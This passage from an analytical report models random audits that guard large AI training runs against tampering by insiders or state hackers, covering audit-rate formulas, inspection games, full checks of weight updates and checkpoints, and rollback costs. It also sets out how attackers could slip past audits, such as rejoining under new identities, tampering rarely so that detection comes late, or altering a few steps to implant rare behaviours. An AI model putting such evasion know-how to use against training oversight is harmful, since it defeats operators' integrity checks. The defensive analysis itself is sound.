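At an audit rate of 1 per cent, the audits use 1,000 steps' worth of compute and a successful attacker destroys 3,500 steps' worth. At 5 per cent, the audits use 5,000 and the attacker destroys 700. If the attacker also controls a share β of the checkers, *q*(1 − β) replaces *q* in the damage columns.

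Volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend their computers' idle time to a large calculation, produced the same result more than twenty years ago. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, considers a coordinator that checks each worker's results at random with probability *q*. When it catches a worker, it throws away everything that worker has sent and bars it from the project. If a fraction *f* of workers are saboteurs and each worker handles *n* pieces, the share of wrong results that survive is at most about

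*f* / (1 − *f*) · 1 / (*qne*)

Because *n* is in the denominator, a longer calculation has a smaller share of wrong results. Whatever the length, each saboteur can expect to get about 1/(*eq*) wrong results past the audits, which is 37 at an audit rate of 1 per cent. Multiplying that by 35 gives the 1,300 in the table.

If 10 per cent of workers are saboteurs, each worker does 50 pieces of work and the checking rate is 10 per cent, at most 0.8 per cent of results are wrong, and checking adds 11 per cent more work. Taking a majority vote on every piece at least doubles the work and leaves almost 3 per cent of results wrong. Voting is better when there are few saboteurs and the project can tolerate almost no errors.

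The bound depends on barring the saboteur. If he can return under a new identity after every *l* pieces, the bound rises to about *f*/(*ql*), and lengthening the calculation no longer lowers it. An operator can remove a machine from a cluster, but an attacker with stolen administrator credentials can move to another machine. If the operator treated every machine as a separate case, an attacker with ten machines could plan to alter 100 steps on each, and the surviving damage would be ten times as large. After one detection, the operator therefore needs to examine every machine the same person or software could have reached.

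### What the attacker stands to lose

The table assumes that the attacker doesn't mind getting caught. Suppose instead that his loss from getting caught equals his gain from *P* undetected tampered steps. The best number of steps for him to tamper with then falls from about 1/*q* to about 1/*q* − *P*. At an audit rate of 1 per cent and *P* = 50, he tampers with 50 steps instead of 100. The average surviving damage falls by only a sixth, to about 1,060 steps, because he now escapes 61 per cent of the time. Once *P* reaches about 100, he should expect to lose by tampering with even one step.

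Game theorists call these situations inspection games and have studied them since the 1960s, at first for arms control. In the standard version, the inspection rate that deters cheating depends on the cheater's potential gains and losses but not on the inspector's losses. An inspector who publicly commits to a rate does at least as well as one who keeps it secret. Random audits can therefore use a public rate, as long as the choice of what to audit stays secret.

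Deterrence should work better on insiders than on foreign intelligence services. An employee risks losing his job and being sued, as ByteDance sued its former intern, while a hacker working for another state may lose little more than access to the cluster. An operator who worries mainly about states should therefore set *P* close to zero and use the table without adjustment.

### Choosing the rate

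Let *a* be the probability that someone tampers with the run and *N* the number of steps. The operator pays for the audits in any case and suffers the surviving damage only if there is an attack, so the expected cost in steps is

*qN* + *a* · *d* / (*eq*)

The first part rises with *q* and the second falls. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*q* = √(*a* · *d* / (*eN*))

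| Chance of an attack | Best rate if *d* = 35 | Expected cost | Best rate if *d* = 350 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 2,300 steps | 3.6% | 7,200 steps |
| 10% | 0.36% | 720 steps | 1.1% | 2,300 steps |
| 1% | 0.11% | 230 steps | 0.36% | 720 steps |

Because the best audit rate depends on a square root, poor estimates of *a* and *d* add relatively little to the expected cost, which matters because nobody has good figures for either. If the true chance of an attack is four times what the operator assumed, its audit rate is half what it should be, and the expected cost is only 25 per cent above the minimum. An operator who counted the damage in full, assuming the attacker will be one of the lucky 37 per cent, would raise the audit rate from 1.1 to 1.9 per cent when an attack is certain to happen.

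Ma and colleagues suggest running one extra copy of the model alongside the others, which would come close to these rates. In each step, the extra copy would repeat the work of one of the others and compare gradients during the exchange. If each copy in the example run used 125 GPUs, there would be 80 copies, and one extra copy would check 1.25 per cent of the device-steps for 1.25 per cent more GPUs. To guard against an attacker, the extra copy would need the same separation as any other checker, and the same late random choice of what to check.

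The audit rate should also vary with the damage an attack could do. The attacker will strike where *d*/*q* is highest, so an operator who suspects that a phase is ten times as sensitive should audit it ten times as often. If the first 2,000 steps of the example run were that sensitive and the operator audited everything at 1 per cent, an attacker could target those steps and raise the average surviving damage to 13,000 steps. Auditing them at 10 per cent would remove that advantage and add only 180 steps of recomputation. The same applies to the last steps of a run, because the model has no time to recover from late damage.

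### When a few steps are enough

The model fails if the attacker can achieve their aim with a handful of steps. The hardware studies don't rule this out, because they measured progress lost to random errors, whereas an attacker might want the trained model to behave in a particular way in rare situations.

Suppose that the attacker needs to alter *k* steps and that success would force the operator to repeat the whole run. With a 10 per cent chance of an attack, the operator's best policy is:

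| Altered steps the attacker needs | Best audit rate | Expected cost, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 0.56% |

If an attack needs ten steps or fewer, an extra step's worth of auditing costs more than it saves, so on this calculation the operator should not audit at all.

More auditing is worth paying for if an attack does harm beyond the cost of training, for example because people rely on the finished model. If a successful attack did as much harm as wasting 100 runs, the best audit rate would be 40 per cent for a ten-step attack and 100 per cent for a one-step attack. A 100 per cent rate means repeating the whole run on machines the attacker doesn't control. SpareTrain's 3 to 14 per cent overhead wouldn't apply, because it covers only repeats on the same GPU.

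### Which parts can the operator check every time?

Full checking is practical for parts of the computation that take little work. The weight update is the best candidate because it turns the combined gradient directly into new weights, so an attacker who controls it can change the model without influencing thousands of devices.

With Adam, the update reads four numbers for each weight (the gradient, the two running averages and the weight itself) and writes three. For the example run's 400 billion weights, that moves about 11 TB of data through memory in each step. The checkers could hold their own copy of the weights and optimizer records, 4.8 TB in all, and repeat every update themselves:

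1. They receive the combined gradient, which is 1.6 TB at four bytes per weight. Over a 78-second step, this takes about 20 GB per second.
2. They apply the agreed learning rate and optimizer settings to their own copy.
3. They hash the new weights and compare the hash with the one the cluster reported.

A 1 per cent audit would need thirteen servers, each holding 370 GB of this state and moving about 11 GB per second through memory. Ordinary processors can do that, so the GPUs would stay free for audits. The update treats almost every weight separately, so it involves few sums whose order could change the result. The main exception is the sum that gives the size of the whole gradient, which the operator uses to limit unusually large updates.

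This check would catch a changed learning rate or a skipped update every time. Xia and colleagues tested their aimed audits on the same two alterations, and the audits caught them much less reliably.

The exchange that combines the gradients is harder to check. Eighty copies produce 128 TB of gradients per step, or 1.6 TB per second, which is too much to send to a small group of checkers. The operator could instead draw random weights after the devices have committed to their gradients, and have each device report the weighted sum of its own gradient. Those sums should add up to the weighted sum of the combined gradient. But rounding would make the comparison inexact, and a device could report a false sum, which only an audit of that device would expose.

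Loading a checkpoint is another small operation that can replace every weight at once. The system can hash the loaded data and compare it with the hash from the step that saved the checkpoint. With 125 GPUs per copy, each GPU loads about 38 GB. At an assumed hashing speed of 5 GB per second, this takes eight seconds, so 450 restarts would add about an hour to the 90-day run.

Such checks leave the gradient computation itself to random audits, and TrainSDC's results suggest that auditing only a small part of it would not be enough. In the backward pass, errors in most places did similar amounts of damage. Faults that corrupted ten values raised the Llama model's final loss by 0.0169 when the team used only one of its three measures, repeating the computation of queries and keys, and by 0.0172 with no protection.

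If the operator fully checks the update and the checkpoints, an attacker can only attack through the gradients of individual devices. The gradient exchange averages each of those with the gradients of 79 other copies, which should make a one-step attack harder. The added difficulty depends on how large a gradient the operator's other checks would let through, and nobody has measured that either.

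### Paying for the response

The calculation so far has ignored the compute needed to undo the damage after a detection, which can far exceed the compute used for audits. Suppose that an attacker spreads 100 tampered steps evenly over the example run and the operator audits 1 per cent of steps. The operator has a 63 per cent chance of catching the tampering and, when he does, catches it on average 42 per cent of the way through the run. Rolling back to before the first tampered step then means repeating about 42,000 steps, or 38 days of training, although the audits took less than one day's compute.

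An attacker who only wants to waste compute can get around a higher audit rate by tampering less often, so that the audits still catch him late. If the operator always goes back to the start of the tampering, the attacker can waste about 30 per cent of the run on average at any of the audit rates in the first table.

The alternative is to remove the compromised devices and continue training. Gupta and Vaidya treat correcting a detected error as optional because they expect training to recover, but Altenbernd and colleagues found that language models recover only partly. After a fault, the loss rose, then fell to slightly above its previous level.

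Under the model's assumptions, continuing loses *d* steps of progress for each tampered step, while rolling back loses the steps between one tampered step and the next. With *d* = 35, rolling back therefore loses less progress if the attacker tampered more often than once in 35 steps. In the example above, he tampered once in 1,000 steps, so continuing would lose about 1,500 steps and rolling back about 42,000.

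But the operator would be relying on a value of *d* that comes from random faults. Before continuing, it would want to know which steps the attacker altered and by how much. It can investigate in three ways, at very different prices:

| What the operator recomputes | Compute for the whole run | What it must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 21.6 million GPU-hours | Checkpoints |
| The model copy that includes the suspect device | 270,000 GPU-hours (1.25%) | The combined gradient of every step, 160 PB |
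| The suspect device only | 2,160 GPU-hours (0.01%) | Everything each device received, about 9.8 million TB |

Recomputing only the suspect device's work takes the least compute, about 22 hours on 100 GPUs, but the operator has to keep the inputs of all 10,000 devices because it doesn't know in advance which one it will suspect. The middle option needs much less storage. The operator starts from a checkpoint, applies the saved gradients to rebuild the weights at every step, and then reruns the 125 GPUs' work on the original text. It compares the suspect device's gradients with the hashes that the device committed to. The full cluster could do this for the whole run in 27 hours.

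Keeping 160 PB would be expensive, but the operator could keep only recent combined gradients. Two weeks' worth is about 25 PB, or 2.5 TB per GPU, which could go on the servers' local disks. A second copy could be stored elsewhere in case an attacker deletes the first. If tampering began earlier than that, the operator would still have to choose between a long rollback and a model it can't fully account for.
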